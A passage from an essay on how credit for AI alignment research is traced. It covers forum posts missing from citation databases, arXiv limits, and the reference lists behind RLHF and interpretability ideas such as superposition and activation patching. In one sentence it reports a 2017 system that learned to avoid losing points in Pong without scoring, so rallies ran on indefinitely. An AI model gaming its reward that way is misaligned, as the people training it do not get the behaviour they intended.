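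Authors may also think a post isn't respectable enough to cite. Yalvacer suspected that reports for policymakers largely ignore research on the forums partly because of the lack of a tool, but also thought that most posts about AI weren't fit to appear in such reports. The second point matters more for tracing because, as Gilbert's account of citation would predict, an author who doubts that reviewers will accept a forum post has a reason to leave it out even when citing it is easy.

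Even when a paper cites a forum post, the link may be missing from a citation network, because a database built from journals and conferences has no record of the post to match the reference to. If the database does create a record, it may not collect the post's own links, in which case the trace stops at the post.

Google Scholar finds documents by searching the web, so it could include forum posts, but its guidelines require a website's content to consist primarily of scholarly articles, such as papers, technical reports, dissertations and preprints. LessWrong would have trouble meeting this condition because it publishes all kinds of writing, though the Alignment Forum is more likely to qualify.

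Google Scholar has indexed some individual posts. *Google Scholar will count a blog post as an article* (2014) described this happening to a blog post that somebody had cited. In *What are the requirements for being citable*, a LessWrong discussion from a few years later, one author reported that Google Scholar had indexed the Alignment Forum version of at least one post but listed no citations for it. In 2022, commenters on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* found only about 48 links from the whole EA Forum, some with the wrong titles.

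One commenter thought Google had found the posts because academic papers cited them. Another, who worked in search engine optimisation, thought Google had judged the posts to be scholarly, and blamed the wrong titles on missing information in the forum's web pages. If the first commenter was right, Google Scholar would be missing posts that influenced papers without being cited, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for omitted influences.

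The technical problems are fairly easy to fix. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, got his website into Google Scholar by adding a few hidden labels to each page that give details such as the title, author and date. The SIGCSE journal club, a computing education blog, uses a service called Rogue Scholar, which gives each post a DOI and shows citations to it. In 2022, a developer of the EA Forum was willing to add similar labels. Most of these discussions are several years old, so coverage may have improved, but nobody seems to have published a systematic check of any of the forums.

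LessWrong has its own citation record. Under a post, the site lists later posts that link to it. These lists make it easy to follow an idea from one forum post to another, but not from a university paper to a post or from a post to a company's product. A study based on them would probably make the forums look more self-contained than they are, for the same reason that a study of journals alone makes the forums look irrelevant.

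Citation databases may also miss some company research. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its work as web articles on a site called Transformer Circuits. Unlike most forum posts, these articles have formal reference lists, so it is easy to see which sources the team cited. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of how well the main databases cover the site. A low citation count for a Transformer Circuits article could therefore mean that few people cited it or that the database missed the citations.

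### Moving posts to arXiv

Some people in the alignment community have argued that authors should put their best posts on arXiv. A paper there shows up in Google Scholar, can accumulate citations, and establishes that the author had the idea first. Other researchers can also cite it without embarrassment. Supporters said this could take less than an hour for a post that already looked like a paper. One commenter who had prepared summaries of evidence for governments and companies said that such summaries almost always left out work that wasn't in Google Scholar or a publication repository.

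Other people's experience suggests that turning a post into a paper often takes much longer. One author logged 89 hours turning a post into an arXiv paper, after spending perhaps less than 20 hours writing the post. A paper on what goes wrong when people optimise for an imperfect measure took about a hundred hours beyond the original post and its discussion. It had received 57 citations by the time its co-author described it, so the effort may have been worthwhile.

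arXiv also turns some posts down. It rejected one about "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. The author had first submitted a printout of the web page, and commenters blamed the formatting, but arXiv then rejected a properly typeset version as well. One machine learning researcher advised keeping a post off arXiv if it had taken less than 300 hours of work, to avoid annoying the moderators.

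Some commenters also objected to the idea itself. One thought arXiv would add little except status, since the forums already came up first in searches about AI safety. That may be true for readers, but status affects what authors are willing to cite, so it matters for tracing. Another said that some writers avoid publicity because they don't want to speed up AI development. Their work would remain hard to trace even if submitting to arXiv were easy.

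arXiv has since become more restrictive. Since 1 October 2026, it has allowed each submitter only two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv decides how to handle authors who use AI tools. Submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and had generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. The limit has not yet brought the total down. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions in October, a new record.

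Two papers a month is enough for most people who write on the forums. The limit would be a bigger problem for a proposal by some supporters of the idea to pay someone to convert and submit other people's posts, because a single account can now submit at most 24 papers a year. Submitting borderline posts has also become riskier, because rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy. Large teams can get around the limit more easily. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so co-authors can take turns. A company team of twenty could submit forty papers a month.

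An earlier change to arXiv's rules probably matters more for forum writers. Gault (2026), a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, reports that in January 2026 arXiv started requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. This is a bigger obstacle for an independent researcher with no contacts than for a graduate student.

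In late 2025, arXiv also stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. The Decoder notes that these were never officially accepted types, but moderators had let some through. The change doesn't affect ordinary research papers, so a forum post that reports an experiment can still qualify, but one that argues for a new way of thinking about alignment might count as a position paper. Conceptual posts may therefore be the hardest to move to arXiv, and they are a large part of what the alignment community claims credit for.

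After arXiv rejected one writer's long series, the writer posted it on OSF, a more permissive repository. A LessWrong commenter recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy index, because Google Scholar picks up its entries automatically. In the commenter's experience, this increased visibility but not citations.

When a post is later turned into an arXiv paper, the paper's date may be months or years after the post's, which can reverse the apparent order of two discoveries. The paper's reference list may also be misleading. A co-author of the paper that had taken 89 logged hours said that a lot of the conversion time went on extra writing, figures and citations, and thought these were valuable additions. But references added during the conversion, like those that Teplitskiy's respondents found while drafting, can't have inspired the original work. A historian should compare the two versions and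 give more weight to sources cited in the post.

### Mentors, shared offices and job moves

Some researchers don't publish formally because they already talk to the people they want to reach. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons alignment researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding machine learning venues. According to Transformer, one was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Others were that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them.

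*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the community where these conversations take place. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines four parts of the community's culture: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that community building and research reinforce each other.

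Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student reads forum research about making such models safer. Ahmed and colleagues say that real people have taken a very similar path. The example also shows how an idea could get from a forum into a company's product without a citation. If the student tries an idea from a forum post on the job and it works, the company may never publish the result. If it does, the authors may cite only the papers that reviewers expect to see.

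This route is plausible, but the example is hypothetical and doesn't show that any particular technique travelled that way. The study is about how the community sustains itself and deliberately doesn't examine neighbouring communities in depth, so it can't show that the alignment community relies on conversation more than academic machine learning does. University researchers also have supervisors, seminars and friends in other laboratories. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed worked on this research, has described a second project by the same group on the working practices of alignment researchers. That project would be a better source of evidence on how ideas spread from person to person.

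Fellowships are one of the clearest routes by which ideas spread without a citation. MATS pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors, and its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. Suppose a mentor tells a fellow about an unpublished experiment at the mentor's company, and the fellow repeats it, improves it and writes a paper. The fellow has no document to cite, and the paper may present the starting idea as original. If the mentor is a co-author, the author list hints at the source but doesn't show who contributed which part of the idea.

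Shared workplaces make such exchanges more likely. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and says most Bay Area safety researchers have close friends or colleagues at the leading companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, found it much easier to vet people he already knew. Some of this closeness just reflects the field's small size, but a lack of citations between two groups still doesn't show that they worked independently.

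People also take methods with them when they change jobs. A founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, came from leading AI companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Researchers also commonly move from universities to companies. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions had gone into industry. Someone who learned a technique as a doctoral student might use it for years at a company without thinking it needs a reference.

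But conversation can also make a reference list more informative, as when a colleague recommends a paper and the author cites it. In Teplitskiy's survey, the influential early references came from colleagues and talks more often than the late ones did. Most of what gets lost is advice with no paper to cite, such as a warning that a method doesn't work or a suggestion about which problem to try next.

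### When forum posts leave out academic work

Most of the omissions described so far would hide the alignment community's contribution. Defenders of academia can reply that forum writers also leave out academic work, and the complaint from natural language processing researchers is partly about this. Forum writers have some of the same reasons for omitting sources as anyone else, and they face less pressure to look for them. A conference reviewer can ask an author to cite an earlier paper, while a forum post can go up the day it is finished. Readers may point out earlier work in the comments, but the author doesn't have to add it to the post.

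The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the two kinds of omission cancel out. They affect different steps in the history. Suppose a university paper from 2009 gave a forum writer an idea, and the resulting post led a company team to develop a new technique. Assume that the team cites the post with a probability of 30%, that the writer cites the university paper with the same probability, and that the team doesn't cite the university paper directly. These numbers are invented, but they show who gains:

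| What the references contain | Probability | Apparent origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both links | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | University paper |
| Only the company's link to the post | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | Forum post |
| No link from the company to the post | 70% | Company paper |

Most of the time, the company looks like the origin, although the idea came from outside it. If forum writers cited the university paper 90% of the time, the chance of tracing the idea back to that paper would rise from 9% to 27%, but the company would still appear to be the origin 70% of the time. Better citation on the forums would make the academic origin traceable only when the company team had also cited the forum post.

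Missing database records make this worse. If the database has no record of the post, the trace stops there, and the history leaves out both the post and the university paper it cites. Better coverage of the forums would therefore also show more of academia's contribution, at least where the posts cite academic work.

The order could also be reversed, with a forum post inspiring a university paper that a company team then cites. If the university paper didn't cite the post, someone tracing citations would stop at that paper and credit only academia. No study has measured how often forum posts cite the academic work they depend on, or how often university and company papers cite the posts they depend on, so it is unknown which order is more common. Kirchner's team collected many of the relevant documents but didn't trace the citations in forum posts.

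Researchers could make a first measurement of these omissions with fairly little effort. They could take a random sample of technical posts on the Alignment Forum, extract the links, and ask specialists in the relevant academic fields which earlier papers were missing. The specialists would still have to separate work the writer knew about from work the writer had independently repeated. They would probably need to ask the writer which it was.

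## Tracing training from human feedback through its reference lists

Training from human feedback is a good case to trace by hand because its developers published a chain of papers with full reference lists, and one developer later described how the work came about. In this technique, people first choose which of two or more outputs from an AI model they prefer, such as two summaries of the same article. Researchers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each output a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce outputs that score highly. They use the reward model's scores because people could never judge as many outputs as the training needs.

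### From InstructGPT back to 2017

OpenAI used this technique to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

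The paper has 91 references, but two sentences are enough to identify the earlier work its method builds on. In one, Ouyang and colleagues write that their method follows two earlier OpenAI papers, from 2019 and 2020. In the other, they trace the technique to work on simulated robots and Atari games, citing a 2017 paper and a 2018 follow-up.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the technique to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, training GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise text. For summaries, they used 60,000 human judgements to support two million rounds of training. They followed the 2017 paper in asking people to choose between outputs. From two papers by Jaques and colleagues, they took a penalty that keeps the model's writing close to that of the original model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon,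 Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected better data and used larger models, until people preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posters had written.

Each paper therefore cites the 2017 paper directly. Of that paper's 45 references, Ziegler's team and Stiennon's cite none, and Ouyang and colleagues cite one, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A study based on bibliographic coupling would connect InstructGPT to its main predecessor only through that book, which is about the dangers of advanced AI and supplied no part of the method.

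Someone who stopped at InstructGPT's reference list would probably credit OpenAI and DeepMind with the technique, since their researchers wrote the 2017 paper together. The list includes university work that used human feedback for translation and dialogue, but none of the older research on learning from people that the 2017 paper cites. Ziegler and colleagues mention a "long history" of such research, but the three papers they cite in that sentence are all from 2017 and 2018.

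### A formula that outlived its reference

The formula for predicting people's choices shows how a source can disappear from the record. In the 2017 paper, people compare two short video clips of an AI system's behaviour. Let R1 and R2 be the total rewards that the reward model predicts for the two clips. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If R1 is 2 and R2 is 1, the probability is 73%. The 2017 team credits this formula to a 1952 statistics paper by Bradley and Terry, and notes that it is a special case of a rule for predicting choices by the psychologists Luce and Shepard. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R1) gives

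P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2)))

which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Stiennon and colleagues use this second version, with one score for each summary. Ziegler and colleagues, who showed people four options at a time, use the same rule with four terms in the denominator.

None of the three later papers cites Bradley and Terry, Luce or Shepard. This looks like what Merton called "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Stiennon and colleagues instead credit their approach to reward modelling to "learning to rank", a line of research on ordering search results that the 2017 paper doesn't mention. The two accounts lead to academic work in different fields, and the references alone can't show which the researchers had in mind when they designed the reward model.

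### Sorting the 45 references

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. With 700 human comparisons per task, their simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the true score. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

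The references fall into ten groups. The largest is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from people's rankings or ratings of its behaviour. A closely related group covers human-given reward, in which a person trains a system by giving it rewards directly. It includes three works on TAMER, the method on Leech's list.

The table also sorts the references by how they are used in the text. A method reference is to earlier work from which the paper takes a procedure, formula or algorithm, or which it says it follows. A comparison reference is to work that the paper contrasts with or likens to its own. If a paper cites a work more than once, the table counts the use closest to the method.

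| Subject | References | Method | Software or test tasks | Comparison | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Human-given reward, including TAMER | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment writing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Models of choice and ranking | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
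| Software and test environments | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Using preferences outside reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Imitation and related methods | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Choosing when to observe rewards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **45** | **10** | **5** | **8** | **22** |

Some works could go in more than one group. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without being told what it is, is under preference-based learning but could count as alignment writing. So could the paper on choosing when to observe rewards, which Jan Leike, one of the 2017 authors, co-wrote. Moving both would raise alignment writing from three references to five, none of them method references.

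### What the sentences around the references show

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014. Akrour and colleagues worked on much simpler tasks, relied on hand-coded features, and asked people to compare whole runs instead of short clips. The 2017 paper's way of asking for feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, who had tested the idea only with simulated human answers.

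The fourth method reference in this group is to a 2014 paper by Daniel and colleagues. The 2017 team trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, a technique they describe as similar to Daniel's. They then tested how much each part of their system mattered by removing it, a more direct check on a cited idea's contribution than most papers allow. On some tasks, the system did better when it picked clips at random. The reference supplied part of the method, but leaving that part out would have changed some results very little or even improved them.

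The deep reinforcement learning references are easier to judge. The team used one published algorithm for Atari games and another for robots, and took the design of the Atari player's neural network from a third paper. The work clearly depended on these papers, though other algorithms might have worked too. They also make it harder to divide credit between universities and the alignment community, because two of the three came from DeepMind, a company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote one of those two papers and the 2017 paper.

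TAMER has a smaller role than Leech's list might suggest. Christiano and colleagues say that it also learns a reward function from a person, but that its algorithm is less similar to theirs and its tasks are much simpler. They discuss inverse reinforcement learning mainly as an alternative that needs a human demonstration of the task, which is hard to give when the robot's body is very different from a human's. One of the papers they cite on inverse reinforcement learning, from 2000, was among the most-cited works in the CSET study's reward-learning clusters.

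The alignment references come in a passage about motives, where Christiano and colleagues cite *Superintelligence*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a magazine article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the worry that AI systems might pursue goals that differ from ours. They cite *Concrete Problems* again when they report that one of their systems learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. They use the earlier paper to describe this failure, but they don't credit it with any part of their solution.

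### How the lineage changes

Counting only the method references changes the apparent ancestry a great deal.

| Subject | Share of all 45 references | Share of the 10 method references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning | 27% | 40% |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 11% | 30% |
| Models of choice and ranking | 9% | 30% |
| Human-given reward, including TAMER | 11% | 0% |
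| Inverse reinforcement learning | 7% | 0% |
| Alignment writing | 7% | 0% |
| Everything else | 29% | 0% |

There are so few method references that moving one changes the shares noticeably. Ho and Ermon's 2016 paper on imitation is the hardest to classify. The team cites it as evidence that a certain type of algorithm works well when the reward changes. Counting it as a method reference would lower the share for preference-based learning to 36%. Adding the five references for software and test tasks instead would lower it to 27%, the same as its share of the full list. But no reasonable recount would make TAMER or alignment writing a main source of the method.

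This evidence helps assess the two accounts of the technique's origin given at the start of the dispute. Leech was right that the technique had university predecessors, but Akrour's and Wilson's papers have a better claim to that role than TAMER. *A genealogy of AI safety* is right to connect *Concrete Problems* to the 2017 paper, which cites it and shares two of its authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. But the connection is through people and motives, and calling it a "clear lineage" without saying so misleads readers about where the method came from.

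The 2019 survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* supports this reading, describing the 2017 paper as extending earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues also present scale as their main contribution. However, the survey's description may come from the 2017 paper's account of related work, so it is not independent evidence of what the team used.

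One weakness of the method count is that "follows the same basic approach" can mean that a team borrowed the approach or only that the two approaches are similar. A team that worked out the approach independently and then found Akrour's papers could have written the same sentence. "Closely follows" is stronger evidence of borrowing, but it doesn't show when the authors first read Wilson's paper.

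The other weakness is that a reference can matter a great deal without supplying a method. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, the highest rating was for references that had motivated a whole project. If the 2017 team would not have started without *Superintelligence* or *Concrete Problems*, the paper depended on them, even though this sorting counts them as background. Keeping only method references removes courtesy citations, but also most of the evidence about why people did the work.

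### What the researchers wrote elsewhere

The later papers state their motives fairly openly. Ziegler and colleagues thought learning from people's judgements of language mattered for both capabilities and safety. Stiennon and colleagues were motivated partly by longer-term concerns that AI systems might not do what people want. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as part of a programme to align AI with human intentions, and note that several proposals for controlling superhuman systems build on the same technique. They cite an Alignment Forum post, but to point to further research, not as a source for their method.

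Christiano (2023) gives the fullest account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano had thought since at least 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to fail for sufficiently capable systems, and wanted to work on fixes. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many in alignment, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He worked on the basic technique partly to show that it could work, so that people would take the harder problems seriously.

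Christiano recalls first posting about the topic in 2015. One of his early posts, *Efficient feedback*, describes much of the later method. Its example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. People rate the answers, but their time is expensive, so an "evaluator" learns to predict the ratings and helps train the system. People continue to rate new answers in the meantime. Christiano discusses whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them, and suggests asking people about the most informative cases. He presents all this as research still to be done, and says he wants it for "AI control", or keeping AI systems doing what people want.

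The 2017 team used a learned evaluator, comparisons, and a way of choosing which cases to ask people about, but didn't cite the post. The three language-model papers don't cite it either, although a system that answers questions is closer to InstructGPT than to a robot doing backflips. All four reference lists also omit a related post, *Approval directed agents*, which proposes a machine that estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action.

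Christiano was on the 2017 team and already knew what was in his own post, and the team may have seen no reason to cite a member's informal proposal. It would therefore be a mistake to treat these posts as outside influences that the team concealed. But the omission matters for credit, because someone who used only the reference lists would find university precursors from 2012 and no sign that an alignment researcher had proposed something similar on a blog.

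*Efficient feedback* also makes it harder to tell how much the 2017 paper drew on the earlier university work. The post mentions active and semi-supervised learning as established fields, but not TAMER or preference-based reinforcement learning, and it calls a learned evaluator "a very straightforward approach". Christiano may have had the basic idea independently and come across Akrour's and Wilson's papers later. He may also have known of them and not mentioned them in an informal post, or a co-author may have brought in the papers. In each case, the university researchers have priority for the methods they published first, but it is uncertain how much the 2017 team relied on their work.

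The retrospective also describes influences that no reference list could have included. Christiano first considered using simulated feedback, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more compelling. In mid-2017, Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, helped him build a prototype with an older type of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI, convinced that language was the most important area to study, and in 2018 started the larger team that produced the 2019 paper. A little of this appears in the acknowledgements, where Stiennon and colleagues thank Irving for guidance and "inspiring conversations".

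Christiano wrote this account about six years after the first project, while defending the project against people who thought it had done more harm than good. He could have misremembered some details or made the plan sound more deliberate than it was. The early posts support his account of his motives, but they neither confirm nor contradict what he says about Amodei's advice or the prototype's performance.

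Christiano's career also shows why it is hard to assign the technique to one community. According to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI. He wrote the posts while still a university student, so sorting his work by institution would classify them as academic.

### Would others have done it?

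The trace shows that most of the technical parts existed before 2017, which makes it more likely that somebody else would have combined them. Akrour and Wilson had published their methods by 2012, but the algorithms the 2017 team used to train its robots and game players dated from 2015 and 2016. The combination had therefore been practical for only a year or two. Other researchers were still working on learning from human feedback, and the 2017 team cites another paper on it from that year.

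On the other hand, if most researchers thought human feedback was too expensive, they had little reason to try it. Christiano's motive would then have mattered even though the method was available. We can't tell from the reference lists whether it did.

The evidence is better for the move to language models. Ziegler and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent work. Böhm's team learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries, then used it to train a summariser with reinforcement learning. People preferred its summaries to those of a system trained on a standard automatic score. Other researchers had already used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. Someone would probably have soon applied the technique to larger language models, although a summariser has a much narrower task than a general assistant.

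If Böhm's team took its basic method from Christiano's 2017 paper, its work shows only that others were quick to extend the technique. The work is much stronger evidence that the technique would have appeared without Christiano's paper if the team took the method from the older university literature. Someone could check this in the same way, by reading what Böhm's paper cites each reference for.

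People in the alignment community have argued about this too. Christiano said in 2023 that as the technique became more useful, it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". A critic in the comments replied that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own system for training on human feedback. The critic excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The two releases were nearly two and a half years apart, not a year and a half as the critic said, which makes the critic's argument somewhat stronger.

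A reply under the same post suggested that someone else would have developed the technique, and pointed to John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. He specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so the reply thought he would "pretty obviously" have tried this or something equally good. This is plausible, but Schulman also worked at OpenAI and had co-written *Concrete Problems* with Christiano and Amodei. His example suggests that the technique didn't depend on one person, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the technique would have appeared without the alignment community.

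The argument is also unusual because the alignment community has reasons not to want the credit. Many members worry that human feedback made language models more profitable and thereby sped up the development of dangerous systems. If others would soon have done the work anyway, Christiano deserves less credit for the technique and less blame for its effects. His critic thought ChatGPT had brought the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities, and his case depended on the work having made a large difference. Neither had counted references, and a count would not have changed the argument much, because both already agreed on who had written the papers.

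## Disputed origins in interpretability research

The papers on human feedback share many authors, so that technique was fairly easy to trace from one paper to the next. Interpretability is harder to trace because two groups studied the inner workings of language models with similar methods, but for several years they published in different places and often didn't read each other's work. When a newer paper resembles an older one that it doesn't cite, its authors may have rediscovered the idea, known the older work and left it out, or done something new that only looks similar. Dates, the wording of the papers and the authors' replies to critics can sometimes show which of these happened.

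### How the field split in two

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of the two groups in *Mechanistic?*. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing detailed studies of what neural networks learn about language. Many used probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a fact, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. Others looked for neurons tied to particular concepts or studied which words a network attends to. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and the main NLP conference added a track for the subject in 2020.

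The other group started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of posts that he and other OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. He wanted to distinguish their work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Researchers from this project then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the approach was new to computer vision but continued other people's existing work in NLP.

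Many people joined the mechanistic group from outside NLP, often because they thought understanding language models could reduce the danger from advanced AI. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their research on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Much of the disputed work therefore appeared in places that citation databases cover poorly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, supports this part of the history. It says the field's most accessible introductions are scattered across blogs and lists, and all seven it names have Olah, Neel Nanda or Lee Sharkey as first author.

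Once the mechanistic group began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote six of them, including Jacob Andreas, who joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe also point out that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability start their reviews of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out at least five years of work.

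The quoted posts are good evidence that people were annoyed, but weaker evidence of how often the mechanistic group overlooked earlier research. People don't post complaints about papers that cite NLP research thoroughly, so the complaints can't show whether the omissions were typical. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from the NLP side and cite their own earlier papers as part of its history, although they discussed the article with Olah and Nanda.

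"Mechanistic?" is also limited by how it sorts papers. It counts a paper as mechanistic if the lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP if they have close ties to the NLP interpretability community. This suits its argument that "mechanistic" has become a label for a social group. But it would be a poor basis for a citation count, because people tend to cite people they know, so researchers should expect each group to mostly cite itself.

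The alignment community may also deserve less blame than the complaints suggest. In an analysis of a leading machine learning conference in 2020, Saphra found that over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any NLP conference. Ignoring NLP was common across machine learning, and researchers who moved from vision to language would probably have brought the habit with them whatever they thought about AI risk.

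Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with real discoveries. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" using induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier "A" and look at what came next. NLP researchers had already described single attention heads with predictable behaviour. The Anthropic team explained how two heads work together, which excited the NLP researchers too.

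### Superposition and disentangled representations

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a 2023 series of forum posts that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research. His most developed example concerns neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Olah and colleagues called these neurons polysemantic and described networks as storing concepts in superposition. But Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had written about "entangled" representations in 2012, and by 2022 there was enough work on disentangling them for a survey. In 2016, Arora and colleagues used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model.

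These dates give the older researchers priority for the general problem. Whether the newer work only renamed it depends on whether the two ideas are the same, and a small example shows a difference. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores the amount of "cat" in an image, c, and the amount of "car", r, like this:

neuron 1 = c + r

neuron 2 = c − r

Both neurons respond to both concepts, so the representation is entangled, but the concepts are easy to separate. Adding the two neurons' activations gives 2c, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2r. This works because the directions for "cat" and "car", (1, 1) and (1, −1), are at right angles.

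If a network has to store three concepts in only two neurons, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so the concepts interfere and no rotation will separate them completely. In an interview with Filan, Casper used "superposition" for this kind of overlap and "disentanglement" for the broader aim of matching each neuron to one concept, so the terms are close but not interchangeable. Casper traces the idea of packing many concepts into few dimensions to a 1989 paper by Thorpe on "distributed coding", so it was not new in 2020.

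Olah's team also seems to have known about the older literature. According to Casper, their 2020 article mentions work on entanglement but gives no citation for it. Tracing its reference list would therefore reveal no link, although the text shows that the team had at least heard of the research. Casper thought that the group's 2022 work discussed its predecessors much more thoroughly, and told Filan that "there is citation". Superposition thus combines known work, which the early papers barely cited, with some new analysis.

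Casper was more critical of *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 Anthropic paper. It introduced a component that makes neurons compete, so that each one responds to fewer concepts. Neuroscientists call this lateral inhibition, and disentanglement researchers had already used it. Filan objected that the paper uses the term "lateral inhibition", so he didn't get the impression that its authors had reinvented the idea. Casper agreed that they probably knew of it, but he worried that readers might hear of this one method through the safety community and never learn about the alternatives.

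Casper's critics on the forum made a similar objection. One doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's papers with similar experiments, and said that academics always grumble about missing citations. Casper replied that the main problem was a separate vocabulary that led to confusion and redundant work, rather than the missing citations. His claim could be true even if Olah's team had read every earlier paper, and it is different from claiming that they took the idea from someone else or were unaware of it.

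Rediscovery is more plausible among people who joined later. Casper had often heard members of the safety community advise junior researchers to start projects rather than read much of the literature. Someone who followed this advice could easily learn about polysemantic neurons from Olah's articles without ever seeing the word "disentanglement".

### Activation patching and a popular guide

Activation patching is a way to find out which part of a network matters for an answer. A researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies the activity of one part from the first run into the second, and checks how far the answer changes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% after a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and 5% after one about the Colosseum. The researcher copies one layer's activity from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 35%. The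 share of the effect that this layer restores is

(patched − second run) / (first run − second run) = (35 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 40%

Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed the technique to ROME, a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on how language models store facts. He did so in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which he wrote partly as "a canonical source" for the field's terms. But Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups, Vig et al. and Geiger et al., had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

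In ROME's variant, Meng and colleagues disturb the input with random noise and then restore parts of the original activity, whereas Geiger's team copies activity from a run on a second real input, as in the example above. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how Geiger and colleagues used an early form of their approach in 2020 to explain how language models handle negation, and developed the theory behind it in 2021 and 2022.

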